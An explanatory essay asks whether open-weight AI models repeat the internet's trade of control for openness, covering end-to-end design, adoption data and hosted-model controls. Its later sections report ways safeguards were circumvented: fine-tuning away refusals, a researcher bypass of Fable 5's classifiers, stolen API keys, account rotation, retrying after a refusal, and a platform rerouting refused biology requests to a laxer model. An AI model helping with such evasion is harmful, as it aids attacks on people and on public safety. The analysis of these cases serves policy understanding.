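# Do open-weight AI models repeat the internet's trade of control for openness?

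## What did the internet give up for openness, and what would it mean for AI models to do the same?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it without asking permission. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba and the American companies Meta and OpenAI have all released models this way. A hosted model, by contrast, stays on its owner's computers, and users reach it only through a service whose operator can monitor requests, refuse them or close an account.

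People who argue over whether developers should publish weights often treat the internet as the precedent. The early internet let anyone attach a machine and offer something new, but it had no central place from which somebody could stop abuse. On this view, open weights likewise let anyone build and use models without permission, but leave nobody with a central means of stopping misuse. Defenders emphasise the freedom, while critics emphasise the loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits downloadable models with decentralising power and enabling safety research. It also warns that some models might enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards, and that keeping certain other models closed might concentrate a great deal of power.

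Whether the precedent fits depends on what the internet's designers decided and why. Their original reasons had little to do with freedom.

### The end-to-end argument

The internet cuts data into packets, and machines called routers pass the packets along until they arrive. Designers of such a network have to decide what else it should do, such as guarantee delivery, encrypt everything, or remove duplicates. The end-to-end argument, which Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) made in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, applies to functions that need the knowledge and help of the programs at the two ends of a communication. It holds that those programs should carry out such functions themselves, because a version inside the network will always be incomplete and can at best improve performance.

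Their main example is a file that has to travel from computer A to computer B without damage. A program on A reads the file from disk and hands it to the network in packets; a program on B collects the packets and writes the file to its own disk. Five things can go wrong:

1. The disk at A returns bad data.
2. Some piece of software makes a mistake while copying.
3. A processor or memory chip has a momentary fault.
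4. The network loses, alters or repeats a packet.
5. One of the computers crashes halfway through.

Suppose the engineers now make the network perfectly reliable. This prevents lost and altered packets but none of the other failures on the list, so the file can still arrive damaged and a careful transfer program has to check it anyway. The program uses a checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents that will almost certainly change if the contents do. Once B has written the file to disk, it reads the file back, recomputes the checksum and sends the result to A. If the result matches the checksum stored with the original, the transfer is complete; otherwise, the two computers start again. This procedure catches all five failures, wherever they happen, and it works just as well over a mediocre network as over an excellent one, which only saves some retries.

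Saltzer and colleagues had seen the opposite assumption fail at MIT. A network there checked every packet on each hop between gateways, the machines joining one local network to another, so programmers assumed their data was safe. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million it handled, and over time it corrupted source files of an operating system. The owners had to compare their files with old printouts by hand.

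The end-to-end argument has limits, and "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" calls it "not an absolute rule, but rather a guideline". If a network drops one packet in a hundred, a file of 100 packets arrives whole only about 37% of the time and a file of 500 packets less than 1% of the time. Resending the whole file after each failure soon becomes impractical, so some reliability inside the network is worthwhile. The paper's aside on encryption is more relevant to misuse. According to the paper, an application that wants privacy should do its own encryption, but a system's designer might also want the network to encrypt everything automatically, in case a misbehaving user deliberately sends out information that should stay inside. The paper treats this as a separate requirement. The end-to-end argument applies to functions that the endpoints want performed, so it doesn't address how to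 stop an endpoint from misbehaving.

### How a point about errors became a point about permission

*The Rise of the Middle and the Future of End-to-End* (Kempf and Austein, 2004), edited for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that looks after the internet's technical design, traces how the end-to-end argument grew to include openness, user choice and the easy development of new services, which "were not part of the original articulation". By 1996, a statement of the internet's architectural principles limited the network's job to moving packets efficiently and flexibly, and added: "Everything else should be done at the fringes."

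A network built on that principle has simple, general machinery in the middle. Email, the web and multiplayer games run as software on the computers attached to it, and the routers carry their data without being designed for any of them. Saltzer and colleagues had already given a practical reason for this design. Engineers often specify a network before anyone knows what people will use it for, so the functions they add to help may well be the wrong ones.

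The social consequence is known as permissionless innovation, meaning that people can build and offer something new without the approval of whoever runs the underlying system. CircleID's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) credits the phrase to Vint Cerf, one of the internet's founding engineers. It is usually contrasted with the telephone network, where only the local operator could add a service. The best-known example is the web. OpenStand, a site promoting open technical standards, quotes Leslie Daigle of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes the internet's development, as saying that Tim Berners-Lee did not have to ask a central authority before writing it. The IETF's *Permissionless Innovation* (2013), from the body that writes most of the internet's standards, makes the same point about Facebook, which started without getting a permit, building a new network or negotiating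 with anybody. Kempf and Austein point out that putting up a web page with downloadable software is far easier than persuading a string of network operators to modify their equipment.

Permission here means the network operator's permission, and the law still applies. The Internet Society's *Permissionless Innovation* clarified this after readers took the phrase as an attack on the rule of law and intellectual property. The internet's design may also deserve less credit than it gets. *Designed for Change* (2009), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, rejects the idea that a single decision about where to put functions made the internet open. It agrees that practically anyone with an idea can write and deploy an internet program, but it also mentions a standard worldwide platform and minimal expense. If those conditions contributed to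 the internet's burst of invention, removing the gatekeeper from another technology might not produce the same result.

### What was missing once users stopped trusting each other

The internet grew out of a small, closed circle of mostly academic users who trusted one another. These conditions lasted until about November 1988, when Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a self-copying program that disabled more than 6,000 computers. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) calls the episode a watershed.

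In *Rethinking the design of the Internet*, Blumenthal and Clark (2001) asked how changes in the internet affected the end-to-end argument, which Clark had helped formulate. They noticed that the 1984 examples all assume willing cooperation between the two ends. In a file transfer, for instance, the users at both ends want the file to arrive intact. With spam, a break-in or a flood of junk traffic, one party wants something the other doesn't, so a check that depends on the goodwill of both is useless. They thought this loss of trust might be the most fundamental change the internet was going through.

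Recipients can still defend themselves with anti-virus software or by deleting what they receive, but this puts the burden on the victims. The alternative is a control point, a place in the system where one party can block, monitor or change what others do. According to Blumenthal and Clark, traffic has to pass through the control point, and its operator has to be able to see enough of the contents to decide what to do. The internet met neither condition very well. Routers recompute the best path as they go, so packets between two unspecified machines don't have to cross any single point, and senders can encrypt the contents. Investigators who want to listen to a group of suspected terrorists can't force them to use only software that complies with the law, and being able to listen to everyone else does little to help.

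The internet still had one point of control, the internet service provider. Most users reach the internet over a single connection, so their provider can watch and filter what a known customer does. Blumenthal and Clark expected governments to take an interest in these companies for that reason. They still wanted to keep the network open, and asked readers to imagine an internet on which every new application needed a licence.

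The internet gave up a place where a third party could see all the traffic and stop some of it. Its designers never built one, for sound engineering reasons, at a time when hardly anyone on the network needed stopping.

### What a person gets by downloading a model

A trained model is largely a long list of numbers. When a user types a question, the computer combines the text with those numbers in a fixed sequence of calculations to produce an answer. Finding the numbers is the expensive part. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Once the list is finished, copying it costs almost nothing.

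Someone who has the file can run the model on their own computer, so that confidential records never leave the building, or on rented ones. They can also study its inner workings, pass copies on, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further to change its behaviour, at a small fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning can turn a general model into one for legal drafting or for a language that its developer neglected. It can also remove the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists five properties that set downloadable models apart, taken from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to adapt and run them locally, no way to withdraw access, and no way to monitor or moderate use. Enthusiasts want the first three, but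 the last two come with them because all five follow from the user having the file.

The developer of a hosted model keeps control over it after release. According to Zhang, the developer can update the filters, revoke a customer's access, watch for patterns of abuse, or shut the system down.

Several arrangements lie between complete secrecy and complete openness. The table follows the scale in Bengio and colleagues, and its last column is based on Zhang's distinction between models with published and unpublished weights. An API lets one program send requests to another.

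| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Can the developer still change or withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; the company keeps the model to itself | Yes |
| Hosted access | Use it through one particular application, such as a chatbot | Yes |
| API access | Send it requests from the outsider's own software | Yes |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt it, through the company's service | Yes |
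| Open weights | Download it, run it and modify it | No |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also examine how the developer trained it, under a licence that limits use | No |
| Fully open | The same, without restrictions on use | No |

In public discussion, people often call everything in the bottom three rows "open source", which is misleading. Open-source software comes with its source code, the instructions that programmers write and read, usually under a licence that lets people do nearly anything with it. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that a user who has only the weights can change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) go further and object to describing a whole AI system as either open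 or closed. They divide the system into computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), operational control and records, and human labour, each of which can be more or less open than the others.

The weights matter most in the trade of control for openness, because anyone who has them can use the model without the developer's involvement. A licence may still give the developer legal control over that use. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but according to Özcan and colleagues the models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes anyway. What a licence allows can differ from what people are able to do, and the comparison with the internet is mostly about what people are able to do.

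### Four claims to test

The slogan that the internet traded control for openness is too vague to be true or false. It contains four claims, any of which could be true of the internet but false of AI models.

One claim for openness is that people can build without asking permission. The contrast with a closed system is weaker for AI than it was for the internet and the telephone company, because outsiders already build applications on hosted models through an API, mostly unhindered until the company objects. Counting the products that run on open weights therefore proves little. Better evidence would be work that hosted access would have blocked, such as a version for a minority language that no company cared to serve, a medical tool for records that cannot leave the hospital, or research that needs to look inside the model. The claim would be weaker if people doing such work managed equally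 well with hosted models, or if licences and the price of hardware brought back a gatekeeper. Blumenthal and Clark thought they saw something similar in 2001, when the lone inventor in a garage was giving way to the startup with tens of millions of dollars. If only well-funded companies can afford to run the best downloadable models, few people will benefit from being free to build without permission.

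Under the bargain, central means of control also disappear. This is more literally true of models than of the internet, which had no central control to lose. A developer has full control over an unpublished model. It can test the model, keep dangerous material out of the training data or decide against release, but once it publishes the weights, it no longer controls the copies. Evidence for the claim would include altered copies circulating after the developer had withdrawn the original, or misuse that the developer could not detect. Safeguards that survived determined fine-tuning would be evidence against it, because the developer's decisions would still limit what strangers could do with the copies. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate even as developers improve them. If the controls on hosted models achieve little, a developer gives up less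 by publishing.

Another claim is that protection is hard to add later. Bucknall and colleagues describe the internet's retrofit, the addition of protection to a system already in wide use, as slow for both practical and economic reasons. Kempf and Austein thought that adding security to existing protocols was necessary but would never be enough, because designers need to decide who trusts whom before they start. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it. In one respect this is harder than securing the internet was, because the owner of a vulnerable computer generally wants the repair, while someone using a model to do harm will keep the old copy. The claim would gain support if unprotected versions stayed in use and remained capable enough to matter. It would lose support if developers could build in durable protection before release,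 making a retrofit less necessary, or if defenders could fix the weaknesses a model might exploit before anyone exploited them.

Finally, control returns at other points, as it did on the internet through service providers. Blumenthal and Clark's two conditions also apply here. Use of the model has to pass through the control point, and whoever runs that point has to see enough to act. Possible control points include model hubs (sites such as Hugging Face, where most people download open-weight models) and inference providers (companies that run models on their own hardware and sell access to the output). A hub can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misusers but a weak one to determined misusers, who may already have a copy or know someone who does. The relevant evidence is whether harmful use passes through such control points at all, or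 happens on private machines with files shared directly between people.

Blumenthal and Clark found public communication much easier to control than private communication, because anyone who wants to reach the public has to advertise, use common standards and show what they are offering. By the same reasoning, authorities should find it easier to act against a company selling access to a modified model than against a person running one at home. It also matters who holds the control that returns and how they use it. In 2001, internet service providers stopped some residential customers from running web or game servers at home and reserved that right for businesses that paid a higher fee. A model hub or inference provider that imposed similar restrictions would take away some of the freedom to build without reducing misuse.

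## Have open weights brought innovation that nobody had to approve?

In her 2010 book *Internet Architecture and Innovation*, Stanford law professor Barbara van Schewick explained in detail why the internet's design encouraged invention. According to Stanford Law School, she argues that a large and varied group of people could try out their ideas, mainly because developing a new application was very cheap, but also because the network did not interfere with people's choices.

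The web shows how this worked. Tim Berners-Lee needed two programs: a server that hands out pages and a browser that requests and displays them. He could write both himself, run them on computers that were already connected, and give copies to anyone interested. If nobody had wanted the web, he would have lost only some of his time.

Cheap failures matter because most new ideas fail. If each idea has a 1% chance of catching on, a company that tries ten has about a 10% chance of at least one success, while five hundred strangers trying one each have a chance of over 99%. A company that was very good at picking ideas could close that gap, but van Schewick's examples suggest that insiders often aren't. Students started Google and Yahoo!, and users of web servers wrote Apache, which became the most popular web server. She argues that such projects would never have started if network providers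 had been able to charge them for access, because a fee can stop an experiment as effectively as a refusal.

### The same steps with a downloaded model

Someone who has downloaded a model can experiment in much the same way. They can run it privately and see whether it does anything useful. If it falls short, they can fine-tune it, often with a method called LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. A table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which a model might have, contains about 16.8 million numbers. A typical LoRA add-on for that table has about 65,000, or 0.4% as many, which is why hobbyists can afford to train one.

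They can also compress the model through quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. A model with 20 billion weights takes up 40 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight but only 10 at 4 bits, with some loss of accuracy. They can combine two fine-tuned versions of the same model by averaging their weights. They can also sell the result, or sell access to the original. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, through a single marketplace. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5, OpenAI's leading hosted model at the time.

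A customer of a hosted model can do some of this too. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune its models through an API, but only on its own servers and under its own rules about the training data. Compressing or merging a model requires access to its weights.

The comparison with the internet is weakest on hardware. A student's computer could participate fully in the early internet, but the best downloadable models are too large to run on one. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, the openness advocate behind the Firefox browser, compares models on a widely used index of ability. The best model that ran on a single server was ten points below the top score, and the best that ran on a single graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI work, was 23 points below.

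### What people download

The records of Hugging Face, the main model hub, are the best evidence of how many people have used open-weight models. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Hugging Face, obtained the site's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Many of the remaining downloads come from automatic software that keeps fetching old models without really using them. To reduce this effect, the team based its main trends only on downloads made within a year of a model's creation. Annotators also recorded the size, origins and training methods of 2,875 of the most popular models.

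The developers of open-weight models look a lot like van Schewick's large and varied group. Models made by companies accounted for 69% of downloads up to 2022 but only 37% in 2025, while the share for models made by unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%. Much of the change followed the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with downloadable weights. Thousands of people built small add-ons for it, many of which made it produce images in a particular artistic style. Each add-on was an inexpensive experiment that needed nobody's approval, and most presumably led to nothing.

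The most popular models include adapted versions of other models. In 2025, compressed models made up about 12% of downloads, models fine-tuned with methods such as LoRA about 9%, and merged models little more than 1%. Longpre and colleagues also describe a new layer of groups that specialise in repackaging other people's models to run on ordinary equipment. Three of these groups accounted for more than 22% of downloads in the most recent year.

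A lot of this activity is useful without being inventive. A developer known as Bingsu uploaded adetailer, one of the most downloaded entries of all time. It is a set of small models that find faces and hands in a picture so that an image generator can redraw them properly. Bingsu's other big success is a mirror, a copy of somebody else's model kept in a convenient place. Uploads called "misc" and "dependencies" appear further down the list. The growing share for individuals therefore means that more people distribute models, though they may not be inventing anything.

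The average size of a downloaded model grew from 827 million weights in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median only rose from 326 million to 406 million. A model of that median size runs comfortably on a laptop but is tiny compared with the best chatbots, so most downloads are of models far from the frontier.

### From downloads to use

Researchers measure a model's use by counting tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes, because a downloaded file might serve a million customers or never be opened. Nagle and Yue collected daily figures between May and September 2025 from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests from customers' software to hundreds of models. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the total market. They expected its customers to be unusually willing to try open models, since those customers had chosen a service that makes switching easy. Closed models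 still accounted for about four-fifths of the tokens and almost all the revenue.

Two other companies that route requests to models have newer figures. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) and heise online (2026) reported data from Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reported data from Databricks, whose index covers thousands of businesses.

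| Source | Traffic measured | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Kitson | Vercel | April 2026 | 13% | not given |
| Kitson | Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| heise online | Vercel | reported October 2026 | over 70% | not given |
| Blake | Databricks | July 2026 | 7% | not given |
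| Blake | Databricks | November 2026 | 31% | not given |

The three services have different customers, so only changes within one service mean much, and those changes are large. OpenRouter seems to have moved in the same direction, since Mozilla found that eight of its ten busiest models in August 2026 had open weights. But at Vercel, Anthropic's hosted models alone took 64% of spending that month. Customers appear to use open models for large volumes of cheap work and pay more for closed ones when they think it matters.

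Price explains much of the growth. In 2025, the open models on OpenRouter cost about a sixth as much as the closed ones, weighted by use, and scored about 90% as high on a test of PhD-level science questions. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which also used data from Microsoft's cloud service, found open models 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same ability. Competition keeps the price down. None of the 16 companies selling DeepSeek-V3 needed DeepSeek's permission, and each can lose customers to the others.

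Low prices support the claim indirectly, because van Schewick's mechanism depends on cheap experiments. But they don't show that anyone is doing anything new. A company that moves its customer-service chatbot from a closed model to an open one saves money and adds millions of tokens to the count of open-model use, but its customers may not notice any difference. Nagle and Yue estimated that such switching could save users $24.8 billion a year, but that figure leaves out the cost of rebuilding systems and anything customers care about besides price and test scores. Their data also exclude fine-tuned models and models that people run on their own machines, where one would look for invention.

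A better clue comes from Fireworks, an inference provider that runs models its customers have customised. The company says these models process more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Lambert (2026) in *How big is the open model economy today?*, who calls all the available measures of adoption "incredibly imprecise". Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* puts OpenRouter's entire traffic in a week of November 2026 at 210 trillion tokens, or 30 trillion a day. The Fireworks figure is the company's own, and a few big customers might account for most of it. Even so, it suggests that people modify weights on a scale that the public rankings largely miss.

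Many projects stall before they reach the public. In May 2026, SlashData, a research firm, and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models had them running in a finished product, compared with 63% for closed models. The most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure and computing, cited by 27%, followed by security and compliance, then maintenance. Only 17% complained that the models weren't good enough. Nobody refused these developers permission, but they ran into the kind of expense that van Schewick thought would have stopped Yahoo! and Google.

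### Is it the weights that matter?

Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher who has written about open-source software for decades, argued in 2026 that the debate is too focused on weights. His main example is also Apache. In the mid-1990s, Netscape and Microsoft, competing to control the web, built as many features as they could into their web servers. Apache stayed small and had a clean way to attach extensions, so anyone could add a feature without asking permission or waiting for the next version. Within a few years, Apache was far ahead of both companies' servers.

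O'Reilly thinks modular design did more for Apache than its licence did. Unix, an older operating system, attracted many outside contributors although AT&T owned it and licensed it on proprietary terms. OpenOffice, a free set of office programs, had the right kind of licence but never attracted much of a community because it was built as one large block. In his view, a market stays open when people can easily replace one part with a better one. He therefore calls open weights "table stakes", a minimum requirement for taking part.

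For AI, the other parts include the standards that connect everything and the harness, which is the software around a model that supplies it with files, tools and instructions. One of those standards, the Model Context Protocol, came from Anthropic, which doesn't publish the weights of its leading models. Addy Osmani, who organises a conference with O'Reilly, told him, "Almost nobody I work with is tinkering with weights". He said they constantly rewrite the harness instead.

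If that is typical, a good deal of permissionless innovation is happening on top of hosted models and can't be credited to open weights. The market does seem to have the flexibility that O'Reilly wants, because customers who can switch models quickly are harder to lock in. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reported Vercel data showing that AI models have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old.

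O'Reilly still sees a reason to want the weights. He reports developer Drew Breunig's observation that with each new version of the leading closed models, more of their behaviour moves out of instructions that a customer can edit and into the weights, where only the company can change it, so the model becomes "an appliance you rent". Breunig has started using GLM and Kimi, two families of Chinese open-weight models, because he finds that they follow directions better in his own harness. That is one developer's preference. Osmani's remark is likewise one man's impression of the people he works with, and the Fireworks figure suggests the opposite. Being able to swap models protects a customer only if a suitable replacement exists. A downloaded model remains available as a fallback even if every hosted service changes its terms.

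### What outsiders still cannot do

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defended the company's downloadable Llama models by comparing them to Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most of the world's web servers. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) reply in *Open-Access AI* that outsiders can do much less with weights than with source code.

They point to two habits that made open-source software work. One is the pull request, in which an outsider writes an improvement and offers it to the project. Intel and AMD, for example, regularly contribute code so that Linux runs well on their chips. The other is the fork, in which somebody takes the whole project in a new direction. Apple did this when it built the core of its operating systems from existing open-source code.

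Outsiders who have only a model's weights can't rebuild it or find out for certain why it has a particular flaw, because nobody can recover the training data from the weights. Nobel and colleagues think that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into something as good as Llama 3, because the improvement depended on materials that Meta kept. Outsiders must therefore wait for new base models from the few companies that make them. Those companies' reasons for publishing may not last, since Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its cost to the owner.

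A model's licence can also reintroduce the need for permission. Meta's licence for Llama forbids certain uses and requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's agreement.

The criticism about training data has become stronger since 2024. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data made up 79% of downloads up to 2022, but only about 39% in 2025. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none provided the information about data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

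That objection is weaker if the comparison is with the internet rather than Linux. Berners-Lee couldn't inspect or rebuild the routers that carried his web pages, and didn't need to. Permissionless innovation on the internet meant building on top of a system that other people had made. By that standard, a model whose origins are secret can still support a great deal of invention, as long as its users can run and adapt it. Nagle and Yue argue that because anyone can use an open-weight model without paying its developer, it pushes down the price of other models, whether or not its training data is public.

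The objection about licences also applies less widely than it did. DeepSeek published its R1 model under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software, and explicitly allowed people to use it for training other models. Nobel and colleagues agree in a longer article, *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), that open-weight models have let researchers and small companies build specialised tools for medicine, climate and materials science without paying billions of dollars for training.

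Their criticism still matters for flaws that the user can't see. A checksum reveals a damaged file, but a hospital that adapts a downloaded model has no equally simple check for bias in the original training data. It may have to ask the developer to fix the model, much as a customer of a hosted model would.

### Would a hosted model have been enough?

Some products need a copy of the model. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf to diagnose the plant's disease. The model is on the phone, so it works without a signal, where a hosted model would be useless. The developers could have bought a private copy of a closed model, but only if its owner agreed to sell one. Mozilla's other example is a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence designed to keep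 the recordings with the communities that supplied them. A hosted service might have worked technically, but the broadcaster would have had to find a company willing to support the language and then hand over the recordings.

Research is a harder test of whether open weights matter, because scientists can do a lot through an API. Nobel and colleagues cite an experiment on mathematical reasoning that depended on open weights, *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. In 2024, OpenAI had shown with its hosted model o1 that a model can answer hard questions better if it spends longer working through them, but had not published its method. Muennighoff's team looked for a simple way to get the same effect.

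The team started with a downloadable model from Alibaba that had 32 billion weights and fine-tuned it on just 1,000 questions with worked solutions. Then they changed how it ran. A model of this kind writes out its working, produces a marker that ends the working, and gives its answer. If the marker came too early, the team's software replaced it with the word "Wait", and the model carried on and sometimes corrected a mistake. This raised the score on a set of problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition from 50% to 57%, though the set has only 30 problems, so the gain is two more correct answers. More impressively, this small amount of training produced a model that beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics.

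The researchers could have done part of the work with a hosted model, since several companies sell fine-tuning as a service and 1,000 examples is a small dataset. Using the marker would have been much harder, because they had to see the model's reasoning and change it partway through. OpenAI doesn't show customers its models' raw reasoning. A company could offer a setting that makes a model think for longer, but researchers would then be testing the company's idea instead of their own. Muennighoff's team also published its modified weights so that anyone could repeat the experiment or try a different word. A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model can't distribute copies of it.

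But the experiment still depended partly on a hosted model. The worked solutions in the training set came from Google's Gemini, whose weights are closed, so Google could have withdrawn access.

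## What control does a developer give up by publishing a model's weights?

Google can withdraw access to Gemini because it runs the model on its own computers. The operator of a hosted model has six main controls, including withdrawal, and the table below compares them with what remains after a developer publishes the weights.

A developer that hosts its model can also filter requests and answers, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers while a customer is using the model, and block anything that looks like a dangerous cybersecurity task. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who finds a small gap in the filter will usually get help only with those requests and not with a serious attack.

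| Control | What the operator of a hosted model can do | What remains after the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying customers | Refuse whole countries, demand proof of identity, or admit only trusted organisations | A licence can forbid certain users, but the file works for anyone |
| Filtering requests | Check every request and answer, and block some | Whoever runs a copy decides whether to filter |
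| Monitoring use | Keep records and search them for patterns of abuse | Nothing, unless the user picks a service that keeps records |
| Banning accounts | Cut off a customer | A private copy needs no account |
| Repairing safeguards | Change them for every user at once | The developer can publish a safer version, which users may ignore |
| Withdrawing the model | Switch it off | The developer can stop distributing it, but existing copies keep working |

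The operator's controls all depend on users connecting to its computers. Someone who runs the model privately doesn't need that connection, so the developer can't filter or record their exchanges with the model. Training a model to refuse certain requests affects every copy, but users can remove that training by fine-tuning. A developer that publishes weights keeps full control only over any hosted service it runs itself.

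### Two releases in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the order unprecedented and notes that it covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

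Although the order concerned only foreigners, Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it had to comply immediately and could not reliably check nationality in real time.

According to Anthropic, the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had made the model identify some software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that several, including one from the open-weight Kimi family, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a broader reason in his letter to the company. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

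Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts more harmless coding work. In late June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had been unable to sort its users by nationality overnight, but two weeks later it could readmit them by organisation. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to both models returned the next day. When Fable 5 returned, every user got the repaired safeguards, including any who didn't want them.

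On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, explains that it went first to subscribers to Z.ai's coding service. For three days, GLM-5.2 was available only as a hosted model, which Z.ai could have switched off. On 16 June, the company published the weights under the MIT licence. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's evaluator of AI models, gives that date as the release date.

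CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and found that the model's safeguards let it help develop cyber exploits. It also noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. After a bypass of Fable 5, a repair reached every user within three weeks, but no one could push a repair to the copies of GLM-5.2 already in circulation. Z.ai couldn't have ended even hosted access by closing its own service, because NVIDIA had offered the model on its own site since 2 July, according to the chipmaker's *GLM-5.2*.

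The US government could therefore remove an American model worldwide by writing to one company. After 16 June, neither the US nor the Chinese government could have removed GLM-5.2 by writing to Z.ai.

Export law doesn't follow this division neatly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether using a hosted model counts as an export, because the rules concern the release of technology and a Fable 5 user never sees the weights. Giving a foreigner the weights probably is a release, although the rules exempt software that is already widely available. The legal case for controlling Fable 5 was uncertain, but the government could at least send the order to its developer.

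Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) treat GLM-5.2 as a response to the American order and say in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that its timing was no coincidence, but the dates don't prove this. Z.ai can't have trained a model with 753 billion weights overnight, and Codersera's *GLM 5.2 Just Launched* notes that the company had released GLM-5.1 in the same way in March, to paying customers first and as a download later. Z.ai might have brought its announcement forward or chosen its wording to take advantage of the shutdown. It promised "no regional limits, technical access without borders" in a description of the model quoted in SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*, but that slogan would also have suited a launch planned months earlier.

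### What an operator sees and what it misses

The loss of control matters more if operators of hosted models use their powers effectively. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Anthropic could often see an operation while its organisers were still building it. From a single account, the company's investigators traced about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 fake commenters to a French advertising agency, and they removed the account before the sites had much of an audience. They also watched a group in northern Yemen use Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Within hours of test-firing one, the group asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. An outside investigator would normally have to work this out from wreckage and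 public sources.

Some safeguards worked well. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals used Claude for several weeks. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher had to use two of Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly provided clerical help.

Anthropic's account also contains many failures:

- A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, the passwords that connect a customer's software to a model. The requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners. The attacker got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.
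- One user in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news.
- Claude refused to write a report for a user linked to Chinese state security. The user tried again and got a document naming ten private citizens for the authorities to "control".
- Anthropic learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from outside investigators, and of a Kenyan one from OpenAI.

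One case shows how hard it is to keep a determined user out. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised its users' locations and used a service that kept no record of their requests. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and later changed the software so that any biology request Claude would refuse went to a more permissive model.

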